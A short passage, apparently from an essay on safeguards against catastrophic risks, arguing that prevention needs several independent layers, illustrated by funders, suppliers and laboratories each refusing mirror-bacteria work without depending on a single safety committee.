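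Not every safeguard has all these drawbacks. People can add many safeguards such as stored food, better ventilation and vaccines without blocking useful discoveries or needing secret police. These do cost money, and they are little use against a hostile AI. Where prevention is the only defence likely to work, people need several different ways of preventing the same mistake. For mirror bacteria, funders could refuse to pay for the work, suppliers could refuse to sell the key components and laboratories could refuse to do it. But three refusals would protect little better than one if all three groups relied on the same committee to judge whether the work was safe.
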